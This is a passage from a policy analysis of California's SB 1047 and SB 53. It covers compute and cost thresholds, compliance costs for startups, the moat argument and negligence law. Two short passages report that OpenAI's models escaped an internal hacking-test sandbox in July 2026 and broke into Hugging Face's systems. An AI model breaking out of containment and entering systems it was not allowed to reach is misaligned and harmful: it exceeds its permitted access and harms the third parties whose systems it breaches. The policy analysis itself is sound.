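"Most" allows for exceptions, which could be the models that matter. Nesov considers the statement consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that Opus 5.5 did too, but that several earlier Opus models did not, possibly including Opus 5. If Opus 5 did not, that threshold missed a model that Anthropic itself treats as able to give significant help to people making known biological or chemical weapons. Nesov is an outsider, though, and his earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models was about three times what Kaplan's figures now suggest.

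Defenders of the threshold can reasonably reply that if new dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models, a law covering those models warns the state and other developers before cheaper models catch up. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 3×10^26 operations. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, developers could reproduce it with 10^26 operations about seven months later. That is enough time to publish test results and strengthen some defences, but not to pass most laws. Kaplan's disclosure weakens this reply but doesn't refute it, because a model can advance the frontier in coding, for example, without being the first to offer serious help with weapons.

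### Whether the agency could have kept up

Supporters could also answer that the Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

The agency could have fully addressed the forecasts that the threshold would cover too many models by raising it to 10^27 operations or, as Kumar and Manning suggest, tying it to the largest training run so far.

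The agency's power to lower the compute threshold would have done little about cheap, capable models, because the agency could not change the $100 million floor. With the round figures for the H100 at $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 7.2×10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that would have covered no more models. On B200s at $3 an hour, the same money buys about 1.1×10^26 operations, so any cut below 10^26 would have had no effect. A Claude model trained with 5×10^25 operations on B200s would cost about $46 million, less than half the floor. The floor would also have risen with inflation while the price of a given capability fell.

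The legislature could have changed the floor by passing another law. The agency could narrow the bill as models grew but had almost no power to widen it as they became more efficient, so people who cited the yearly update as proof that the bill would adapt were overstating the agency's power. This limit was partly deliberate, because the floor was a promise to smaller companies that the state would not later bring them under the bill.

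Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 sets no minimum training cost. The California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and reports to the legislature, but only the legislature can change them. To count as "large," a developer must also have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

### What the veto's objection supports

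Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. His point about specialised models was sound in 2024. Biden's order had set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general one. SB 1047 had no equivalent, so a model built to design proteins or viruses could have been well above the federal threshold but far below California's.

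By itself, the objection that small models can also be dangerous is an argument for a broader law, since leaving large models unregulated does not make anyone safer. It supports a veto only if a partial law would make people complacent, block a better law, or have burdens that outweigh its benefits. Newsom stated that it would make people complacent but offered no evidence.

A more careful version of Newsom's position is that heavier duties make it more important to cover the right models. A crude threshold might then be tolerable for a requirement to publish a safety framework, but not for a duty of reasonable care backed by penalties. That would explain why he signed SB 53 a year later with the same 10^26 threshold, but not his warning about false security, which applies just as much to SB 53.

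A law can also give false security because it defines reportable incidents too narrowly, which a better compute threshold would not fix. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report this, because the law's definition of a critical incident was too narrow.

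Newsom has since moved towards the broader reading. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The recommendations followed in November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes state baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. These are proposals, and Newsom had two more years of evidence when he made them. Still, they are hard to reconcile with any reading of the veto that treats covering too few models as a reason to cover none.

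### Triggers based on capability or company size

SB 53 lists useful criteria for choosing a trigger. The reviewers must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The table applies two of these criteria to the main options and adds the problem that Kaplan's disclosure exposed.

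| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Covers capable models that were cheap to train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Usually | Roughly, from the computing cluster | No |
| Training cost | Usually, but it depends on chip prices | With difficulty | No |
| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Only those made by large companies |
| Tested capability | No | Yes, if they can test the model | Yes |

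The law is concerned with what models can do, so a trigger based on capability makes the fewest errors in principle. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto leaned this way in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* summarises the group's view that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, because a small model that helps design malware should attract scrutiny, while a large one used only for business analytics might not. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic also favours combining several measures, including tests of finished models' capabilities and of whether they can evade monitoring. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

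Capability tests would be hard to use in place of the compute threshold because SB 1047 required cybersecurity and a safety protocol before training began, when there is no model to test. If every developer had to test its models to find out whether the law applied, even the smallest would bear some of the costs that the threshold was meant to spare them. A developer that tested badly or not at all might also conclude that it was exempt.

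A rule based on company size avoids the timing problem. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold and instead covers any company that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Such a rule would cover Anthropic, which spends far more than $100 million a year, even though most Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3 at about $5.6 million, just above the bill's $5 million minimum for a single model. But a company with a total budget of $50 million would not be covered, however capable its model was, while a large company would be covered even if its $5 million model only forecast sales.

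A legislature could use different triggers for different duties. It could use company spending for the duties that start before training, when nothing else is reliable, and tested capability for the duties that apply before release. It could then extend the release duties to any developer whose model matched the test results of one already known to be dangerous, much as SB 1047's first draft did. Small developers would have to run a few standard tests, and would have no further duties unless the results were alarming.

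## What the bill would have cost startups and large companies

The bill's duties, and so its direct costs, would have fallen on companies that spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million fine-tuning one. Most startups spend far less, but some of the bill's loudest opponents were startup investors, who argued that the costs would reach small companies anyway.

### The investors' case

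More than 140 founders of AI startups signed the letter that Y Combinator organised in June 2024. They warned that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent", according to Playbook's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). They also argued that liability for misuse could "discourage investment in AI research" because developers often cannot predict how people will use their models, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

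Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also argued that the bill would create a moat, a barrier that protects established companies from new rivals. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a16z partner Midha (2024) called the bill a "regressive tax" because large companies have lawyers and lobbyists who could shape its definitions, while small teams would struggle just to comply. Midha expected most startups to move to other states or countries.

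In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047*, a16z's chief legal officer argued that startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel for work that large companies do in-house, and that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply. The letter's third objection was that a startup that built its product on a covered model could suddenly lose access if the state forced the developer to shut the model down.

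Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, predicted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would leave California and the state would lose their tax revenue. The group also argued that the bill favoured large companies because it burdened frontier models more than derivative models. But a frontier model costs over $100 million to train, and startups are much more likely to adapt someone else's.

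Most of this criticism concerns versions of the bill that the August amendments replaced. An exception is *Request for Veto* (2024), which the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) sent to Newsom in September. It repeats the warnings about uncertainty, compliance costs and liability but does not say which clause would cause these problems.

### Wiener's reply

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied to the two firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that the bill did not cover startups because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Existing law, he wrote, let people harmed by a model of any size sue its developer, whereas the bill let only the Attorney General sue, and only over the largest models. He argued that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California, because its duties would apply to anyone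 doing business there, wherever they had their headquarters. He added that people had also predicted that the state's privacy law would drive the technology industry away, but the industry had stayed.

Wiener was right about most startups but overstated two points. In July the rule on fine-tuning still had no minimum cost, so a developer could fall under the bill without spending $100 million. He also wrote that the state could sue only after a catastrophe, but the final text allowed an injunction before any harm.

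In its August letter, a16z replied that early-stage startups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs. It cited several that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted the cost of computing for a single model, and a startup also spends its funding on salaries, data and many smaller training runs.

The firm also wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. A modified copy could be a derivative, for which the original developer had duties, without making the person who modified it a developer.

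Its third argument was that the bill would soon reach many more companies, since three existing models had already passed 3×10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. All three models came from original training runs, for which the threshold was 10^26.

### Four companies under the final text

The table applies the final definitions to four invented companies.

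| Company | Is it a developer? | What would it owe? | Maximum first civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A builds an app on another firm's covered model | No | No developer duties | None |
| B spends $8 million fine-tuning a covered model | No | No developer duties | None |
| C spends $12 million and 3×10^25 operations fine-tuning one | Almost certainly | All the developer duties, for its new model | $1.2 million, or over $11 million on another reading |
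| D trains its own model for $150 million | Yes, if it used more than 10^26 operations | All the developer duties | $15 million |

Company A would still have been responsible for its own product under ordinary law. But the model's developer could not have used its terms of service to pass on its liability under the bill, because the text the California Legislature approved made such clauses void.

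Company B does not become a developer, however many operations it uses, because it spends less than $10 million. Under the July text, it would have become one if it had reached 3×10^25 operations.

Company C fine-tunes with exactly 3×10^25 operations, where the bill's definitions conflict. Fine-tuning with that amount "or greater" creates a covered model, but the definition of a developer requires more than that amount. Read literally, the bill covers C's model but doesn't make C its developer. A court would probably have held C responsible anyway, and there would be no doubt if C used even one more operation.

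C would have all the bill's duties, from writing a safety protocol before it began fine-tuning to yearly audits after release, even though another company had done most of the training. The size of any penalty is unclear because the bill bases it on a percentage of the cost of the computing "used to train the covered model". That could mean only the $12 million C spent, or it could also include the original training run, which cost more than $100 million.

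A case like C would have been very hard to find in 2024. On H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation, 3×10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 an hour. At that price, $12 million buys fewer than 10^25 operations. C's figures become realistic only with cheaper computing, such as newer B200 chips at about $1.30 an hour. So at first, startups that fine-tuned models would have fallen outside the bill more because they used too few operations than because they spent less than $10 million.

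Company D could also fall outside the bill. With the same H100 figures, $150 million buys more than 10^26 operations only if a chip costs less than about $2.16 an hour. At $4 an hour, D's model would have used 5.4×10^25 operations, and the bill would have required nothing of D.

### Direct costs

Opponents called compliance expensive, but neither a16z nor NVCA put a dollar figure on it. The nearest published estimate concerns a different law. In 2021, researchers led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated for the European Commission that a company making high-risk AI products would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The set-up cost would be roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Complying with SB 1047 would probably have cost more, since ordinary product makers don't have to test whether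 their products could help someone make biological weapons, or defend against hackers working for governments.

The next table uses invented figures for a year of compliance with SB 1047, with each employee costing $400,000.

| | Lean programme | Heavy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for the protocol, tests and reports | $1.2 million (3 people) | $6 million (15 people) |
| Outside audit | $300,000 | $2 million |
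| Outside experts and computing for tests | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Total | $2 million | $10 million |
| Share of a $100 million run | 2% | 10% |
| Share of a $1 billion run | 0.2% | 1% |

Midha's phrase "regressive tax" fairly describes the last two rows, since the same work would take ten times the share of a budget one-tenth the size. But the smallest company paying it would have just spent $100 million on computing for one model. The shares would also be lower if the table counted salaries and data as development costs. The audits would recur every year, though, so a company that trained one model and sold it for three years would pay for three audits.

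Some of the bill's shorter requirements would have taken more work than their length suggests. Developers would have had to keep test records for as long as the model was available plus five years. They would also have had to run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who used it, and report to directors every quarter.

The table leaves out security, which could cost more than everything in it. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI tightened security around training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI said this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Not all of that would count as a cost of SB 1047, since any company would want to protect a model worth $100 million, but the bill could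 have forced a company to spend more, or sooner.

Accountable AI's *SB 1047* argues that the large laboratories could meet the duties because they already spent billions a year on development and had invested heavily in safety. That is convincing for OpenAI or Google, but less so for public or philanthropic organisations and coalitions of researchers that train large models together. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, raised their case with Goldman. The final text exempted government bodies but not charities, so a research coalition with a $100 million model would have needed the same audits as a company with billions in sales.

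### Indirect costs

A startup the bill didn't cover could still have suffered if other companies changed their behaviour. The most serious risk was that developers would stop giving away the models that startups build on, which would have depended on how the bill treated open-weight models. A court-ordered shutdown, a smaller risk, would have cut off customers who used a model through the developer's servers, but not a startup running its own downloaded copy.

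The National Venture Capital Association told Newsom that venture funds usually last ten to fifteen years, so a fund that invested in 2024 would have had to guess what the rules would be in the late 2030s. But the final text gave investors more certainty than they acknowledged, because the state agency could not change the dollar minimums. A startup that never expected to spend $100 million on one training run or $10 million on fine-tuning could have concluded that the bill would not cover it unless the legislature passed another law.

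Investors who hoped to fund the next OpenAI could not rule out that the bill would someday cover their company, because they wanted it to grow past the threshold. The bill's duties would have been a real cost to them, but only once someone was willing to spend $100 million to train a single model.

Mistaken beliefs about a law can also do harm. Opponents who repeated the warning that developers could go to jail might have helped cause the harm they predicted, since a founder who believed it could have moved or given up even after the legislature removed the perjury clause.

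Some indirect effects would have helped startups. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, pointed out in the *Los Angeles Times* that startups would be building on models that someone else had tested. The bill would also have required a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing, but only if a later state budget paid for it.

### Whether companies would have left

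Wiener's argument that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California depends on who the bill covered. a16z objected that the text did not make doing business in California a condition of coverage, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. A company could therefore avoid the bill by moving out of the state. The final text did not add this condition, so the objection still stood when the legislature voted.

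A company that left California but kept selling to Californians would have taken a large legal risk, since states often regulate what outside companies sell within their borders. If it did all its training elsewhere, it would have had a better argument against the duties that applied before training. To be confident of avoiding the bill, it would also have had to give up its California customers.

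Paul Lekas, of the Software & Information Industry Association, thought companies might leave California after weighing the bill's "near-impossible standards" against the value of doing business elsewhere. Last called the idea nonsensical because the bill would not change the supply of talent and capital that keeps companies in California, where 32 of the 50 companies on *Forbes*' list of top AI firms were based.

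The a16z letter offers weak evidence that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California. Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced their moves to Texas in 2020 and 2021, and San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, all before Wiener introduced the bill. These cases are evidence that companies leave California, but not of how much one more law would add to the departures, particularly a law that applies based on where a company offers its product rather than where it has its offices.

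The letter's European example is more relevant. Apple and Meta had said in 2024 that they would withhold some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations, and neither had to move its headquarters to do so. California was therefore more likely to have products delayed or withheld than to lose the companies themselves. However, Apple was objecting to the EU's competition rules for large platforms, which have little in common with SB 1047.

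### Testing the moat theory

Most large AI companies did not want SB 1047 to pass, though they should have if it protected them from competition. OpenAI opposed it, and Google and Meta raised concerns. According to Goldman, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2024 that it was too early for such regulation. Anthropic gave the bill cautious support only after the August amendments. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, also backed it.

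The bill's structure helps explain their reluctance. SB 1047 would have put the costs on the largest developers and exempted almost everyone trying to catch up with them. To protect established companies from competition, a regulation has to impose costs that their rivals would find harder to bear.

OpenAI's opposition shows that it expected the bill to leave it worse off, but critics can answer that the bill could still have harmed smaller competitors more. Midha's version of the argument also covers later years, when lobbyists would shape the definitions.

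This answer works best for companies just above the threshold. In the invented figures, compliance costs a developer about 2 to 9 percent of a $110 million run, but at most 1 percent of a $1 billion run. A company planning to spend $101 million might reasonably cut its run to $99 million to avoid the duties. The bill could have given the largest developers a modest advantage over these companies, but the $100 million needed for computing is a much higher barrier than the cost of compliance.

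Support for the bill also did not simply follow company size. Andreessen Horowitz, which argued on behalf of startups, managed $42 billion of assets, according to Transformer. Last, a startup founder, backed the bill.

### OpenAI's request in 2026

The accusation that AI regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors returned in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

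A year earlier, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had told Newsom in an open letter that no AI regulation should drive startups out of California (Kim, 2026, *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화*).

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI might be able to absorb the costs of its proposal when "smaller upstarts" could not, which could create a regulatory "moat". The proposal fits the theory better than the events of 2024 did. By August 2026 OpenAI was already paying for tighter security, so a law requiring the same of its rivals would have added less to its own costs. In 2024, supporting such a law would have meant volunteering for new costs. But a company that had just lost control of its models could make the same request because it had learned how dangerous they were. We can't tell from the request alone which motive mattered more.

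The effect on small companies depends on which developers the new duties cover. SB 53 requires a less demanding transparency report from frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the amendments. If the monitoring rule applied only to developers above that threshold, Kimura's objection would concern OpenAI's mid-sized rivals, not startups.

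OpenAI has since said that federal safety rules should cover only the leading laboratories and exempt startups and open-weight models. Forkast calls this a moat too, arguing that only rich companies could afford to comply. But exempt companies would face compliance costs only if they grew into leading laboratories.

### What SB 53 can show so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and evidence about its effects on investment and relocation is still thin. Total investment in AI is a poor measure, because a worldwide boom can hide a modest loss to one state. The best evidence so far is indirect. The company that had warned about driving startups away asked California to extend the law after more than seven months under it. Moving to another large state has also become a less useful way to avoid such laws, since New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier laws, according to AEI's *Regulating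 the Frontier* (2026).

This is evidence against the broadest prediction, that any California law on frontier models would drive the industry out. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 requires neither outside audits nor reasonable care. Amendments also cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, while Company D could have paid $15 million for a first violation of SB 1047. If D's revenue were below $500 million, SB 53 would not require it to publish a safety framework.

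SB 53 is therefore a reasonable guide to what publishing plans and reporting incidents would have cost under SB 1047, but a poor guide to the cost of audits or the fear of being sued. If the legislature adopts the independent testing that California's agencies proposed in November 2026, that would be a closer comparison.

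## Whether the duties were ordinary negligence law or something new

Supporters answered complaints about the bill's legal risks by saying that AI developers already had to take reasonable care. Brookings argued that SB 1047 largely clarified what this standard meant for frontier models. That is nearly right about the bill's central duty, but most of the other duties went beyond what negligence law required.

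### How negligence law works

Negligence is the broadest part of tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them. California's negligence law is based on section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The Senate Judiciary Committee listed this section as existing law in its spring 2024 analysis of SB 1047. The section applies to companies as well as individuals and makes no exception for software.

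A person who sues for negligence has to prove four elements, which Daily Journal's *Legal liability concerns in artificial intelligence* applies to AI companies:

- duty: the company owed the injured person reasonable care;
- breach: it took less care than that in designing, developing or deploying the AI;
- causation: the lack of care led to the harm, and the harm was foreseeable;
- damage: the person suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

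Lawyers often explain breach with a formula Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if it costs less than the size of the possible loss multiplied by how much the precaution would reduce the chance of that loss. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $500 million loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would reduce the expected loss by $2.5 million (0.5 percent of $500 million), so a developer that left it out would be careless.

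| Safeguard | Cost | Chance of a $500 million loss | Expected loss prevented | Careless to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguard | $2 million | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Another one on top of it | $2 million | Falls from 0.5% to 0.25% | $1.25 million | No |
| First safeguard, if it also blocks $1 million of useful research | $3 million | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $2.5 million | No |

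The last row shows that reasonable care depends partly on the burdens a precaution places on other people. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan considers this an advantage of negligence law because AI models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer.

Jurors normally decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, without doing this calculation. They decide after the disaster, when a 1 percent risk no longer looks small. If the chance was really 0.1 percent, halving it would save only $250,000 on average, and leaving out the safeguard would be reasonable.

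Causation can be harder to prove than breach. Victims have to show that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented their disaster, which means a chance above 50 percent. Showing that it would have halved the risk isn't enough, so they would also need evidence of how their particular disaster happened, such as the model's logs. Often they won't know that a model was involved. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login.

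### The bill's duties compared with existing law

The table sorts the final bill's main duties by how much they added to the law of 2024.

| Duty | Group | What the law already required |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | Existing law | The same care, at least against injury and physical damage |
| Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Existing standard, but enforceable earlier | A careless release could lead to a lawsuit, normally after someone was hurt |
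| Protect the model from theft and misuse | Existing law made specific | Reasonable care in storing something dangerous |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Existing law made specific | Reasonable investigation of foreseeable risks |
| Be able to shut the model down | Existing law made specific | No set rule, but a jury could find it careless to have no way of stopping a dangerous model |
| Make the model's actions traceable | New | Victims had to establish the link themselves |
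| Write and publish a safety and security protocol | New | Careful conduct, with or without a document |
| Keep test records that others can repeat | New | No general duty |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | New | No general duty |
| Have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance | New | No general duty |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | New | No general duty to tell the state |
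| Protect employees who give warnings | Existing law extended | Protection for reporting a breach of the law, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law |
| Check who rents very large computing clusters | New | No general duty |

Supporters were therefore right about the standard for deciding whether a company was to blame for a disaster, which was the part many opponents feared most. Their argument was weaker for earlier drafts. The March 2024 version required a developer to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, a test that doesn't exist in negligence law.

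The requirement for a written protocol was new because liability for negligence depends on what a company does. A developer that takes excellent precautions without writing them down is not negligent, but it would have broken SB 1047. A company may have to warn people it has put in danger, but ordinary negligence law doesn't require it to report a near miss to the Attorney General or let an auditor inspect its work.

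The officer's statement had to assess the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and describe the materials and tests the officer had relied on to verify compliance. If a chief technology officer had told the state in this document that a model might help with attacks on the power grid, the company could hardly have argued later that such an attack was unforeseeable.

SB 1047 departed most from ordinary negligence law by allowing action before any injury. Negligence requires damage, so if a developer carelessly released a dangerous model and no harm followed, nobody could win compensation. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release. Courts do sometimes step in early under existing law. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended after his ex-girlfriend said she was in immediate danger from him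 (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), included claims for negligence and for negligent entrustment, which means carelessly giving someone a thing they are likely to misuse. But the order was temporary and covered one account, and blocking a whole model that had not yet hurt anyone would have been a much bigger step.

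The new duties could also have affected private lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a company breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm it caused, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A victim suing for negligence could therefore have pointed to a missing protocol or skipped test, if it was related to the injury. Wiener replied accurately that only the Attorney General could enforce the bill, but this did not fully address investors' fear of more lawsuits. Complying with the bill would not have protected a developer either, because courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, and the text the Legislature passed left all other legal duties in place.

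### Whether developers already faced this liability

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told Marcus in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that the duty of reasonable care applied to AI developers "just like everyone else". He thought the bill mostly clarified liability that developers probably already had but few people knew about. He also co-wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a guide to the liability developers could face under US tort law if their models cause large-scale harm or people use them to cause it.

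Much of the expert support for this view comes from Ramakrishnan, but people with different aims agree with him. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, wrote in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability applies unless a law removes it, and that no law does so for software in general.

Opponents could reply that no court had applied these principles to the developer of a general-purpose model. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who favour a role for tort law, conceded in May 2024 that there was "little if any" case law. They could not say how courts would define the developer's duty, recognise a breach, or decide which injuries were unforeseeable, and they expected the answers to differ between states. The American Law Institute did not begin its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to help courts with such questions, until October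 2024, the month after the veto.

Both arguments can be true. A company may be certain that it owes reasonable care and still have little idea what a jury will think that requires. SB 1047 would have reduced this uncertainty by listing precautions and specifying what courts should consider, but it did not define "reasonable" or change the private law of causation.

Supporters also overlooked a gap in existing law. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, but that it covers purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. SB 1047 did not say that its $500 million of "damage" had to be physical. A model might carry out a cyberattack that stops a payment network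 for a day, costing businesses $600 million without breaking any equipment. The businesses might recover nothing in negligence, but under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have argued that the developer had a duty to guard against such an attack. In such cases, even the duty of reasonable care may have been new.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, objected instead that the bill changed too little. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), Weil called it an important first step that fell short, and argued that developers should be strictly liable, paying for the harm their models cause however careful they were. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that existing law is inadequate because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The law already imposes strict liability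 for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

After the developer buys the $2 million safeguard, a 0.5 percent chance of a $500 million loss remains, which is an expected loss of $2.5 million. Under negligence law, the victims bear that loss because the developer was careful. Strict liability would shift it to the developer. The developer still wouldn't buy the second safeguard in the table, which costs more than it saves, but it would have a reason to look for cheaper ones that a jury would never know it had overlooked.

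Ramakrishnan objects that a developer might withhold useful abilities if it has to pay for every harm its model causes but earns only part of the benefit. Courts are also reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous, so Weil's rule would probably need a new law. SB 1047 would not have created that rule, since a developer that took reasonable care would not have violated its duty of care even if a catastrophe followed.

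### Judging care by comparison with competitors

The bill gave courts four factors for judging reasonable care. The most obvious worry is about the factor that compared a developer's protocols with those of other developers. If every company's precautions were poor, a developer might defend itself by showing that its own were no worse.

An American appeal court rejected this defence in 1932, in the case of the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter, but most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. The court, in an opinion by the same Judge Hand, held the owners responsible anyway. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the court based its decision on the low cost of a radio compared with the value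 of the lost cargo.

A court could have treated an AI developer in the same way. If none of the leading companies bought the $2 million safeguard, a developer that also left it out would have a protocol "comparable" to its competitors', which would count in its favour. But the safeguard would have saved an expected $2.5 million, so the court could still find the developer careless. The bill allowed this result because none of its four factors was conclusive.

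Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts still generally treat a failure to meet industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A company that does less than its competitors therefore runs a serious risk of being found negligent, though matching them does not guarantee that it will avoid liability. The bill's comparison with other developers would have put pressure on the worst of them but given less guidance about the best, since a company with a model far ahead of the rest would have had no "comparably powerful" model to compare it with.

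The bill also told courts to consider how faithfully the developer had followed its own protocol. On its own, this factor would reward companies for promising little. To help correct this, courts also had to consider the protocol's quality and how it compared with competitors' protocols, so one that promised much less than the others would count as inferior.

Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability can discourage developers from studying and disclosing dangers, since a victim can more easily prove that a documented risk was foreseeable. SB 1047 addressed this weakness in negligence law by requiring tests and by including, in its fourth factor, how rigorously a developer had investigated its model's risks. Poor investigation would have counted against the developer, so ignorance of a risk would have been a weaker defence. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is not enough,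 and that government or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work beforehand.

### What later court cases show

Since the veto, people have filed many negligence suits against AI companies, mostly over suicides and mental illness. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that it had no special relationship with him and so owed him no duty. A federal court in Florida allowed the negligence claim to proceed, reasoning that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

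The court also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its chatbots' messages. Makers of defective products can be liable under stricter rules than negligence, but courts have often treated software as a service.

The ruling supports the claim that developers already owed a duty of care, but its value as precedent is limited. The court applied Florida law and, because the company had asked it to dismiss the case, had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early wins like this might give plaintiffs "false hope". In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless or had caused the boy's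 death.

California's main test is a group of lawsuits over ChatGPT. In one of them, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide claim negligence, strict product liability and violations of the state's unfair competition law. In February 2026 the California Superior Court grouped that suit with others against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), without ruling on the merits. The group includes 12 suits, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

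A related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 the judge refused to pause it while the state cases went ahead, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco.

OpenAI still disputes how far its duty extends. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

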